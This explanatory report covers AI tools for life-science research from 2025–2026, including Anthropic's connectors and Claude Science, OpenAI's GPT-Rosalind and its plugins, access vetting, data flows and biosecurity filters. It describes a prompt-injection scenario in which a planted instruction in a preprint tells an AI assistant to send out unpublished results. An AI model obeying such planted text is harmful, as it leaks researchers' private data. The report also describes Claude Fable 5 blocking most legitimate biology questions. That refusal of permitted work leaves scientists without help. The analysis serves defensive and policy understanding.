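By default, administrators have less control over desktop extensions than over remote connectors. Remote connectors stay off until an owner adds them, but every member can install any desktop extension in the directory, including ToolUniverse, unless the organisation has turned on its list of approved extensions. Enterprise owners can also stop staff from connecting work accounts to Claude accounts outside the organisation. Without that restriction, a scientist might be able to link company data to a personal subscription.

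Permissions in the original service also stop applying once Claude copies content into a conversation. A colleague who cannot open a Benchling record could still read its contents in a shared chat. Anthropic lets organisations prevent this by turning off sharing for chats that use connectors. BioRender warns that searches, prompts and chosen files go to the AI assistant under the assistant's terms, which BioRender does not control.

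Sage Bionetworks warns that using its Synapse connector with consumer AI services that store conversations may break Synapse's ban on redistributing data. For sensitive or restricted datasets, it recommends enterprise services with guarantees about where data stays, or models that an institution runs itself. But Anthropic offered Claude for Life Sciences, with the Synapse connector, to individuals on its Pro and Max plans, so a researcher could follow Anthropic's instructions and still break the rules that came with the data.

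Permissions also do not protect against hostile instructions in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the documents it retrieves as text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the user. Someone could add an instruction to a preprint or dataset description for any AI assistant to look up unpublished results and send them elsewhere. If Claude followed it, the permission checks would not stop it, because the user is allowed to read those results and to send messages.

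The six launch connectors gave an attacker few ways to get data out. Most only searched and read data, and the 10x connector uploaded files to the user's own account. But Claude also had connectors to Gmail and Slack. The danger is greatest when one conversation combines text from strangers, private data and a tool that can send messages.

Requiring approval for every message or edit reduces the risk, provided the scientist reads each request first. Blocking the tools that send messages or make edits is safer, though a planted sentence could still distort Claude's summary of a paper. Anthropic advises users to connect only services they trust, but that does not solve the problem, because a scientist can reasonably trust bioRxiv as a service without trusting every manuscript on it. Anthropic's connector guide does not cover hostile instructions in documents.

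### Biosecurity in the launch documents

Anthropic did not mention biological weapons, dual-use research or blocked requests in its October or January announcement. The January announcement did cover other concerns, including the privacy of health records and the need to refer patients to professionals. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement whether the ASL-3 classifiers would check text from scientists' notebooks, what would happen if a classifier blocked one step of a long analysis, or how a virology laboratory could ask for an exemption. OpenAI had at least stated in July 2025 that its biological monitors covered ChatGPT agent's calls to outside tools.

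The omission mattered little for the first six connectors, which mostly gave access to published papers, figure templates and a laboratory's own data. It mattered somewhat more for ToolUniverse, which includes AI models of proteins. These are closer to the specialised tools that worried the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic called ToolUniverse's tools "vetted" without explaining what the vetting covered, and the Harvard team had described checking for correct results but not for potential misuse. Anthropic made the January connectors available to all Claude subscribers and did not mention checking their scientific credentials.

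On its later sales page, Anthropic does describe Claude as "built with biosafety guardrails", but without explaining which requests they block. The page mentions Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than those in either announcement.

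## OpenAI's free research plugin and restricted biology model, 2026

OpenAI released two products for biologists on 16 April 2026. One was a free Life Sciences research plugin that connects to more than 50 public databases and tools. Anyone who used Codex, OpenAI's application in which a model writes and runs code, could install it. The other was GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model named after Rosalind Franklin. OpenAI offered the model only to organisations it had approved, which at first had to be enterprise customers in the United States. In *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to get these abilities to scientists while keeping strong safeguards against biological misuse.

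The plugin also works with OpenAI's general models, which any customer can use. Journalists at R&D World, who had no access to GPT-Rosalind, could still try the plugin.

### Inside the plugins

The research plugin is a set of skills for common tasks, such as looking up a protein's structure, searching for a sequence or finding a public dataset. Its sources include PubMed, ChEMBL and ClinicalTrials.gov, so it overlaps heavily with Anthropic's connectors and the academic platforms. OpenAI's figure of 50 is close to Biomni's 59 databases, but ToolUniverse's count of 600 tools is not comparable.

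OpenAI publishes the skills on GitHub, where anyone can read them. One of the simpler ones, *ncbi-pmc-skill*, covers PubMed Central. According to its description, the model should use it when someone wants a concise summary of open-access articles, and should save the raw file only in certain cases. The *ncbi-datasets-skill* is similar but covers NCBI Datasets, a US government collection of genome data. The model uses these descriptions to choose a skill, and with dozens of similar databases, a vague description could lead it to query the wrong one.

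Longer tasks combine several skills. In a sample task on ranking drug targets, OpenAI has Codex first match the names in the question to standard ones and then retrieve the genetic evidence. The matching is necessary because databases often list the same gene under different names.

On 3 June OpenAI added a second free plugin for analysing sequencing data, which it described in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. One of its skills, `scrna-seq-qc`, does much the same job as Anthropic's quality-control skill for single-cell data:

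1. The scientist supplies a table of gene counts in the format that 10x Genomics' software produces, and the plugin passes the request to the skill.
2. The skill chooses cut-offs from the data and filters out cells that fail them.
3. It labels the remaining cells by type and plots them on a map that places cells with similar gene activity close together.
4. It records how it filtered and labelled the cells, and reports any obstacle, such as missing software for detecting droplets that contain two cells.

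The scientist can then inspect and revise the results in Codex. Anthropic's skill stops after filtering. Labelling cell types saves more time but needs closer checking, because a wrong cell type is harder to spot on a plot than a badly placed cut-off.

A second workflow handles bulk RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity across a whole sample. The scientist provides a list of samples, the raw sequencing files and reference files. The plugin checks these inputs and returns a quality report, tables of gene activity from the program Salmon, a record of how it produced them and a list of caveats.

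OpenAI demonstrated the two plugins together on data on tumour DNA in patients' blood. The sequencing plugin turned the records into an interactive notebook, and the analysis narrowed to KRAS G12C, a mutation in a cancer gene. The research plugin then added evidence about drugs that block the mutated protein and about resistance to them. New viewers in Codex showed the mutated position, the matching positions in related proteins and the pocket where a drug binds. KRAS G12C is a very well-studied drug target, so the demonstration shows how the tools work together but gives little evidence of whether they would help with an unfamiliar mutation.

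OpenAI later put these functions into the Rosalind Workbench, which runs in Codex and ChatGPT. On its *Rosalind* product page, OpenAI describes a scientist loading sequencing files, approving the analysis plan, following the run and inspecting the results. The approval step lets the scientist catch a wrong setting before the run starts. The Workbench was still a research preview in late 2026. Despite its name, it works without GPT-Rosalind, and access to the Workbench doesn't include access to the model.

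### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI opened applications to organisations worldwide on 3 June and ended the model's research preview on 11 September. By November it had split access into two tiers, according to its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, the newest model. OpenAI published a safety document for that generation, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on 30 October.

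In September OpenAI promised that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. But only a limited set of Research customers can use GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and Discovery customers must pass another review to use it.

OpenAI described its checks on applicants in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, published in June 2026. The company asks whether an applicant has a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. It also verifies that non-government applicants are real organisations and runs compliance checks on them. Approved customers must limit access to the model to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders.

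After approval, an owner or administrator still has to accept the terms and prices, and a workspace owner then has to give individual scientists permission to use the model. GPT-6 Rosalind Research also stays off for its first two weeks in an Enterprise workspace unless an administrator enables it.

On 15 October, OpenAI announced sponsored access for university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). The head of a US university laboratory, or someone they designate, applies on its behalf. Universities that already have an enterprise agreement must apply through it instead.

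On 29 May, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for work against biological threats. In its announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers vetted developers and US government partners access. The programme's page asks for projects in areas such as disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and invites developers to explain how their application would improve society's resilience. Ordinary GPT-Rosalind customers may use the model only for internal work and cannot build it into a product for outside users.

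OpenAI has two other access routes for its mainline models, the Life Science Research Special Access Program from 2025 and Trusted Access for Biology Research. The table covers the 2025 programme and the routes to GPT-Rosalind.

| Route | Who can apply | What OpenAI checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program (2025) | Selected institutions with a service agreement | The institution | More detail on dual-use questions from OpenAI's models |
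| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Mission, intended use, research oversight and security | Rosalind 5.5 with stricter monitoring |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organisations | The same points, with additional review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for some, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (October 2026) | Laboratories at US universities | The laboratory's eligibility and identity | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and Codex, without access for the laboratory's own programs |
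| Rosalind Biodefense (May 2026) | Developers and US government partners | The applicant and the project's defensive purpose | GPT-Rosalind for biodefence and public health |

The academic plan is separate from ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme that gives 100,000 researchers free use of OpenAI's general models but not GPT-Rosalind. The programme's first wave drew more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places. OpenAI said in an August update to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it would allocate the first 10,000 places by lottery.

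OpenAI's published pricing for GPT-Rosalind took effect on 5 October. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Both Rosalind 5.5 versions cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. On one set of OpenAI's research tasks, the model wrote about 34,000 tokens per task, which would cost about 86 cents plus the input. GPT-6 Rosalind costs three times as much per token, at $15 per million for input and $75 per million for output, according to a newer version of the list. For ChatGPT enterprise customers, OpenAI calls the GPT-6 version's price promotional and guarantees it only until the end of 2026.

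The routes also differ in how they protect data. OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, but its enterprise arrangements do not automatically apply to the academic plan. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not enable "Zero Data Retention", so a laboratory with unpublished sequences or patient data should check the terms that apply to it before connecting anything.

### What the restriction removes

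OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, on life-science data. It also trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI relies mainly on vetting its customers to prevent misuse.

At the June release, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did not have the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from OpenAI's flagship models in real time. OpenAI instead looked for misuse afterwards, using classifiers, account information and, in some cases, specialist review. It could then restrict a customer or withdraw access. An approved gene-therapy company should therefore no longer need a classifier to distinguish a harmless vector from a dangerous virus before it can get an answer about AAV stability.

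The filters still apply to ordinary users. In November, OpenAI listed blocking and monitoring among its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same week, covers biological threats and safeguards for its newest general models, and Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* to the real-time safeguards. A virologist with an ordinary subscription should therefore probably still expect some detailed answers on dual-use work to be blocked, although OpenAI may have changed what it blocks since it described its rules for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

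There is some evidence that the filters are needed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested one of OpenAI's earlier general models for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Without filters, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. SecureBio also found that the best models on its test refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests by combining the model's own training with outside filters. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no outside filters when OpenAI released it, only its own training, so preventing misuse depended heavily on OpenAI choosing the right customers.

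### How much better the special model is

At launch, OpenAI reported results on two public benchmarks. One of them, BixBench, tests bioinformatics and data analysis on realistic problems. OpenAI said GPT-Rosalind scored highest among models with published scores.

LABBench2 covers a wider range of research work, including finding literature, using databases, handling sequences and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model at the time, on 6 of the benchmark's 11 tasks. This count is very weak evidence that GPT-Rosalind is better, because it would win at least six tasks half the time if each result were a coin toss. The size of the gains is more informative, and OpenAI singled out CloningQA, which requires a model to design all the DNA and enzyme reagents for a cloning experiment.

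The third result reported at launch came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model predicted how well sequences would function in one task and wrote new sequences in the other. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and at about the 84th for writing new sequences.

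But these were the best of ten submissions, which makes a large difference. If a model has a 20% chance of producing an excellent answer on each try, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one in ten tries.

The same reasoning applies to percentiles. If a model were exactly as good as the human experts, and its submissions varied as much as their 57 scores do, the best of its ten submissions would score above roughly the 93rd percentile half the time, because 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5. By that standard, the prediction result is only slightly better than a typical expert's best of ten tries, and the generation result is worse.

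This comparison is probably too harsh, since one model's submissions are likely to resemble each other more than different people's. Some of the experts may also have had several tries. Best of ten is a reasonable measure for a laboratory that can test ten candidates cheaply and keep the best one. A scientist who asks only once, or who cannot tell which of the ten answers is best, should expect worse results.

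The June system card allows a more direct comparison, because OpenAI ran the specialised model and the general model it came from on the same tests. OpenAI also ran some of the tests on GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model given about ten times as much computing power.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that outside experts judged (LifeSciBench) | 63.4% | 58.8% | – |
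| Predicting how changes affect a lab experiment (LabWorkBench) | 63.2% | 55.8% | – |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 27.5% | 25.1% | – |
| Long genomics analyses (GeneBench) | 21.6% | 20.4% | – |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
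| Finding the one protein in five that binds its target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed the first four tests, which measure usefulness. The gains on them range from 1 to 7 percentage points, which is helpful but modest. On the genomics test, lower cost may be the more practical benefit, since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31% fewer tokens.

OpenAI used the other four tests to assess risk. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, which contains 156 questions that scientists with doctorates wrote about protocols they had used themselves. OpenAI stated that the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology. In OpenAI's own figures, however, it also trails slightly on published protocols, by about one question out of 108. On the protein test, all three models scored far below 50%, OpenAI's proposed threshold for concern.

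OpenAI dropped the protein-binding test for the GPT-6 version in October and added tests on whether AAV shells package correctly and how coronaviruses enter cells. The new tests are closer to the dual-use questions that separate legitimate virology from dangerous work.

### Free tools and a restricted model

OpenAI's decision to offer the plugin freely but restrict the model makes sense if the added danger lies more in a model's judgement than in its access to databases. There is a good case that it does, since the plugin's databases are public and anyone with a browser can search them. Novices mostly lack the experience to choose between conflicting results or work out why an experiment failed, and a database lookup doesn't supply it. TroubleshootingBench measures some of that experience, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scores nine points higher on it than GPT-5.5.

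Restricting the plugin would also achieve little, because Biomni and ToolUniverse already offered similar access for free. It would mostly hurt students and small laboratories.

The main weakness in this argument is that OpenAI's general models have much the same judgement. GPT-5.5 Pro did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, which OpenAI expected because it had not specifically trained the specialised model on virology or on making biological threats. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests across five targets found evidence that the designs bound.

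Approved customers get a somewhat better model that refuses far fewer questions. Restricting it is still reasonable, since a model that answers sophisticated questions without real-time filters could greatly help someone who intends harm. But the restriction protects the public only as long as the filters on the general models work, because someone who got past them would have most of GPT-Rosalind's ability without being vetted.

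A second objection is that tools and judgement are hard to separate. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about agents applies here too, since OpenAI promotes the skills as a way to handle broad, multi-step questions. The obvious test is to give the same general model a set of risky tasks with and without the plugin. OpenAI did not include that comparison in its June system card, so the claim that free tools add little danger is plausible but untested.

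The plugin's openness also makes it hard to withdraw. Its skills are public text, so a user could adapt them for an open-weight model that has no filters. For now this matters little, because the skills mostly search public records and check sequencing data. It would matter more if OpenAI added a tool that could, for example, redesign a virus's outer proteins. The tool itself would then be part of the danger, which would be a good reason to restrict it along with the model.

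## Claude Science, from June 2026

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Science, a workbench application in which a model can search databases, run code and use a laboratory's computers. The earlier connectors mostly brought papers and lab records into a chat. With Claude Science, a scientist can take an analysis from the first question to a finished figure in one program, and the data files can stay on the laboratory's own machines.

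According to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026), Claude Science runs the Claude models that subscribers already had, including Opus 4.8, rather than a new model. Its closest counterpart at OpenAI is therefore the Rosalind Workbench, not the restricted GPT-Rosalind model.

Anthropic first offered the app as a beta for macOS and Linux, to anyone with a paid plan, and later added Windows. It has since begun moving Claude Science into Claude. According to an undated notice in Anthropic's *Run on remote Linux server*, the company no longer offers the desktop app for download and will soon remove access to it. The rules Anthropic documented for the app in autumn 2026 may change with the move.

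### Agents, databases and biology models

According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the scientist types a request to a coordinating agent, which can start other agents and hand parts of the work to specialists. Anthropic defines a specialist as a named set of skills, connectors and instructions, so a genomics specialist is the same Claude with different tools rather than a model trained on genomes.

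A reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers without a source and figures that don't match their code. Anthropic had reason to add one, as *The Claude Science product guide* (Anthropic, 2026) cites interviews in which 79% of scientists named trust and reliability as their main obstacle to using AI.

Anthropic's *Claude Science* acknowledges that the reviewer compares Claude's claims with the record of what ran but does not run the analysis again. The reviewer could catch a p-value that no code produced. But if Claude chose the wrong statistical test and reported the result faithfully, the text and the code would agree, and the reviewer might find nothing to flag. Scientists can add review criteria for their own field, which should help with mistakes they already know about.

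In its launch announcement, Anthropic says the coordinating agent has over 60 skills and connectors, and the app also draws on more than 60 scientific databases, such as UniProt for proteins and Ensembl for genomes. According to Anthropic's *Connectors and skills*, the built-in connectors only read data, and almost all of them work without an account.

In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) reports that in September it removed lookups for two genomics resources, ENCODE and the eQTL Catalogue, because they failed on every call. Five tools for the UCSC Genome Browser became unavailable in October. But Claude can also write code that queries public databases directly, including many that have no connector.

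For predictions about molecules, Claude Science uses skills from NVIDIA's BioNeMo Agent Toolkit. These connect it to specialised models such as Evo 2, which works on DNA sequences, and Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the structures of proteins and other molecules. According to Anthropic's *Compute providers*, the scientist supplies an NVIDIA access key and either calls NVIDIA's servers or runs the model on a machine with a suitable graphics processor (GPU). The Frontier Model Forum was concerned about this kind of arrangement. Anthropic relies on the same safeguards here as in its other Claude products. The safeguards can pass a sensitive request to a different model.

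### From question to figure

Suppose a scientist has single-cell data from tumours before and after treatment. They want to know which genes for surface proteins become more active, and whether an existing drug might bind the most promising protein. With automatic approval turned off, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The scientist opens a project and points Claude to the folder with the data. A permission card asks whether Claude may use the folder.
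2. Claude may propose a plan, which the scientist can approve or discuss but cannot edit directly, according to Anthropic's *Core concepts*. Since 7 August, Claude has had to wait for approval before running code if the scientist asked for a plan.
3. The basic Python set-up lacks packages for single-cell work, so Claude proposes a new one. A card shows its name and first packages, as Anthropic's *Tools and environments* explains.
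4. Claude writes code to filter the cells and compare gene activity, and asks for permission to run it. The code runs in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the websites it can reach. The data stay in memory between steps, so Claude doesn't have to load them again each time.
5. Claude looks up the leading genes in protein, drug and literature databases. The built-in connectors need no further approval, but a connector that the scientist added needs it for each tool, and so does each new website.
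6. Claude proposes running Boltz-2 on a more powerful machine, and the scientist approves the job. It can run on the laboratory's own cluster over SSH, a secure remote connection, or on Modal, a cloud service that charges by the second.
7. Claude saves the figure with its code, software environment, a plain description and the conversation behind it. The reviewer's findings appear under the message. The scientist can mark part of the figure and ask for a change, and Claude edits the code and saves a new version.

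An approval can cover one action, the conversation, the project or everything the scientist does in the app. Someone who chooses a broad approval early will see few cards later.

On 21 October, Anthropic turned on auto mode by default wherever it was available, so many users have probably seen few cards since then. In auto mode, Claude runs code and calls connectors without asking at every step, and an automatic check blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. A scientist who wants to inspect each step has to turn auto mode off. On 20 October, Anthropic had started listing approval decisions in exported sessions, so a laboratory can at least see afterwards how the app handled each request.

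Jobs on Modal cost money. The approval card shows the machine and the longest time it can bill for, but Claude Science has no overall spending limit, so the laboratory has to set any cap in its Modal account. By default, Claude Science allows ten jobs at once, each for up to 12 hours, so a forgotten batch could use 120 machine-hours. Closing the app does not stop the jobs.

### What stays on the laboratory's machines

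Anthropic said at launch that large or sensitive datasets never have to leave the systems they are on. The files can stay there, but Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, each time Claude responds, the app sends Anthropic the conversation so far, including the prompts, the contents of files Claude has read, the output of its code, the results from connectors and any images it has looked at.

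| Material | Where it goes | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Data files and saved figures | Stay on the computer or server that runs the app | Whatever Claude reads from them |
| Conversation history | Stays on the same machine | The conversation so far, with each request |
| Jobs on the laboratory's cluster | Straight to the cluster and back | Results that Claude reads afterwards |
| Jobs on Modal | Straight to the laboratory's Modal account and back | Results that Claude reads afterwards |
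| Usage statistics | To Anthropic | Account, device and timing data, without research content |

A huge sequencing dataset can therefore stay on a cluster while Anthropic receives only a summary table. But if Claude's code prints the first rows of a table of patients' ages and diagnoses, Anthropic receives those rows. A scientist can prevent this by removing the age and diagnosis columns before granting access to the folder.

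The sandbox only partly protects privacy. It is designed to block most of the user's home folder, but code in one project can read saved results from all the others. Anthropic advises against relying on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files. Jobs sent over SSH run outside the sandbox and can access everything the user's account can open on the remote machine.

Charles University's *Claude Science on Chimera* gives a similar warning about a version that the university's computing centre runs without the sandbox. That version can open any file the user can, and may send file paths, log contents and parts of the data to Claude. The centre also offers a sandboxed version. Biomni's developers had also warned about full system privileges, but Claude Science runs in a sandbox by default.

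Some data also go to outside parties. Several of the protein-structure skills can send a protein sequence directly to ColabFold, a public server, to build a sequence alignment. The AlphaFold2 and Boltz-2 skills do this unless the scientist supplies an alignment. A company with an unpublished drug candidate would want to know this before its first run.

Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may not train models on content from Team and Enterprise customers unless the organisation allows it. On the individual Pro and Max plans, the consumer terms and the user's privacy settings apply. Anthropic keeps records of the requests under its standard retention policy, with a 30-day rule for certain models and longer storage for flagged content. Staff need a specific reason to read these records, such as a safety flag or a security incident.

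Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for Claude Science, and its agreement for protecting US health data does not cover the app. The company tells customers to keep protected health information out of the app, which limits its use for clinical research.

### What an administrator can switch off

An owner of a Team or Enterprise account has to turn Claude Science on before anyone can use it, according to Anthropic's *Enable Claude Science*. The owner can then adjust its features one by one. Anthropic's *Admin controls* gives these defaults for organisations without special health-data settings:

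| Feature | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in connectors and skills (one switch each) | On | On |
| Connectors that members add in the app | On | Off |
| Skills that members write or import | On | On |
| Jobs on the laboratory's machines over SSH | On | On |
| Jobs on Modal | On | Off |
| Outside model servers, such as NVIDIA's | On | On |
| Memory of facts between sessions | On | On |
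| Auto mode | On | Off |
| Access to work saved under another sign-in | On | Off |
| Administrator's control of the list of allowed websites | Off | Off |

An Enterprise owner can also limit several features to certain roles, for example by letting only the computing group use Modal. Anthropic chose the more cautious default for Enterprise customers for auto mode and Modal, but not for SSH. The list of allowed websites does not apply to jobs on a remote machine, so users can get around a tightened list if the owner leaves SSH on.

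Web search, dictation and usage statistics have no organisation-wide switch, although IT staff can turn off web search and usage statistics in configuration files on each computer. Skills that a member has already added keep working after an owner bans new ones, and research data stay on members' computers if the owner turns off the whole app.

### Connectors from outside organisations

In 2026 more outside organisations built connectors for Claude, and any connector that a laboratory adds to Claude also appears in Claude Science. The outside organisation usually runs the connector's server. A laboratory's own developers can build a connector for an internal database, but Anthropic's servers must be able to reach it over the internet. Enterprise customers can instead ask for a private link, which was still in research preview.

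Addgene is a non-profit repository that supplies laboratories with plasmids and ready-made viral vectors, including AAV. It says its connector lets users search and compare these materials within Claude. The connector therefore appears only to search the catalogue, so Claude could recommend the wrong plasmid, but a scientist would still have to place the order on Addgene's website.

LatchBio stores, processes and displays large molecular datasets. In Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, LatchBio says its connector gives Claude verified analysis tools that the company built with makers of laboratory tests, such as Vizgen and Takara Bio. These tools are plausibly useful, because a company that designed a test knows how to process its data. LatchBio also promises high scientific accuracy but gives no figure.

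Helix is building a dataset that links people's genetic data with their clinical records. The dataset had more than 500,000 records. Helix says researchers can use its connector to find its data within Claude Science. That statement doesn't make clear whether Claude sees individual records or only summaries. This matters because connector results become part of the conversation sent to Anthropic.

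### What the first users reported

Anthropic published three detailed cases at launch, all from scientists who had used the app before its release. They are best read as case reports, because Anthropic chose them, the users made the judgements, and none had a comparison group.

Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, built a system of about 20 skills for writing long scientific reviews. Agents read thousands of papers and store each paper's main claim and key number in a database. Other agents then write the sections and draw figures from that database, while reviewer agents check accuracy and citations. Such a review could previously take Lecoq's team up to two years. Lecoq now has about ten such reviews, many over 100 pages long.

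That is a striking change in output, but the two-year figure is an upper limit from memory, and nobody compared the quality of the new reviews with that of the old ones. Agents also checked the citations. Lecoq's team was still working with experts to improve these agents, which suggests it did not yet consider them good enough. The Next Web worried that tools like this could flood an already strained literature with machine-made papers. A useful test would have specialists check a random sample of claims from each review without knowing which reviews the agents wrote.

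Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), studies how thousands of small inherited variants affect the risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. Francis said that Claude Science cut the time needed for comprehensive analyses of these variants to about a tenth. The group validated the results independently, which makes this the strongest of the three reports.

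The time saving is harder to judge. It is Francis's own estimate, and Anthropic gave no hours or number of analyses. The research began before Claude Science existed, so the group already knew much about its data and methods, and a repeat analysis is usually faster than the first. It is unclear whether the tenth includes validation time. A general coding agent might also have saved much of the same time.

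Manifold Bio, which designs drugs that home in on particular tissues, used Claude Science to choose targets for its latest experiments. Claude assessed each candidate's presence on the cell surface, movement within cells and safety, and ranked the candidates by criteria the company had drawn from its own data. Manifold preferred the app to a general coding assistant because the app could do the whole job with past programmes as context. Anthropic gave no results from the experiments, so it is unclear whether Claude's targets were better than the ones Manifold's scientists would have picked.

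In a shorter testimonial on Anthropic's product page, a user reports that Claude Science immediately found a laboratory virus contaminating their RNA data, after the team had struggled with the problem for most of a year. This claim is easier to check, because another scientist could match the suspicious sequences to the virus's genome. It is still a single success, and the page doesn't mention any false alarms.

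Northeastern University collected views from scientists who had not been part of Anthropic's launch. *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery* (Poltorak, 2026), published on release day, introduced eight of the university's scientists, including Jeffrey Agar and Michael Pollastri. The headline presents them as optimistic, but the university had asked them how they already used AI in their research or, if they didn't, whether they would like to try it. Their optimism is therefore an expectation about a product released that day, and carries less weight than Francis's checked results.

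Anthropic's economists later studied a much larger group for *How scientists use Claude* (2026), analysing 207,000 research sessions to learn which tasks scientists gave Claude and why some got more use than others. The larger sample avoids relying on a few enthusiastic users, but frequent use doesn't establish that Claude's answers were right.

### Seats and credits for academics

In August 2026, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for one year to scientists at universities and non-profit research institutions worldwide. Standard seats are free. Premium seats cost $15 a month and have five times the usage limit, so a laboratory with six premium seats would pay $1,080 for the year. Anthropic said it intended to go well beyond the first 10,000.

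The principal investigator, who heads the laboratory, has to apply and pass verification, and can then add the group's other researchers. Students don't have to prove their own credentials, but Anthropic relies on the principal investigator to decide who gets in. A one-person laboratory qualifies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. Companies and contract research organisations have to buy an ordinary plan.

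Claude Science is on by default for these laboratories, but the principal investigator has to switch on the PubMed, ChEMBL, bioRxiv and clinical-trials connectors. Some universities also provide access themselves. Harvard, for example, offered the app to everyone with a Claude licence from the university (*Claude Science now available*, 2026).

Laboratories that need more can apply for research credits. At the June launch, Anthropic offered up to $30,000 each to as many as 50 projects, mainly in biology, and Modal added up to $2,000 in computing for some of them. In August, Anthropic raised the maximum to $50,000 per project and invited applications from other sciences.

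Applications for credits also go through a biosecurity assessment, which Anthropic (2026) says in the programme's rules is meant to make sure that a project does not raise concerns about speeding up harmful applications. The rules don't specify who carries out the assessment, what would cause a project to fail or whether an applicant can appeal, though all of Anthropic's decisions are final. A virologist with a legitimate but sensitive project therefore can't easily predict the outcome. For the seats, Anthropic's announcement mentions only the check on the principal investigator.

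Residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, cannot receive credits. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews and, where the law allows, let Anthropic use their names and likenesses in its advertising. Whether a scientist received credits is therefore relevant when judging a later success story about Claude Science.

In August, Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models, because the more capable Claude Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. The limit applied even to researchers who had a seat or a grant of credits.

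## How Claude Fable 5 blocked and then partly reopened biology, June to September 2026

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, was the strongest model Anthropic had offered to the general public, but it answered almost no questions about biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. In August Anthropic let Fable 5 answer most everyday and medical questions, but the model still blocked much of what a virologist or drug designer would ask.

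### Why Anthropic blocked nearly everything

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations. The difference is in the safeguards.

Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. At the June launch, it said it doubted this was still enough, because well-resourced groups might use the model for highly risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. The concern about well-resourced groups was a change from 2025, when Anthropic's ASL-3 rules were mostly about people with a basic technical education.

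Anthropic's main published example was a test on AAV, the virus that carries genes in gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, which also supplied data for OpenAI's test of GPT-Rosalind. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models.

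Anthropic argued that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test only partly supports this, because Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. A dangerous virus would also have to infect people and spread between them, and the test measured neither.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company's assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. This was a stronger claim than in 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. The paper also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which said several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

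Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5 until it had a more precise filter, which it estimated would take weeks or months. Blocking biology broadly instead let programmers and most other customers use the model immediately, while biologists waited. It also let Anthropic start selling the model sooner, at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

### Classifier, rules and safety margin

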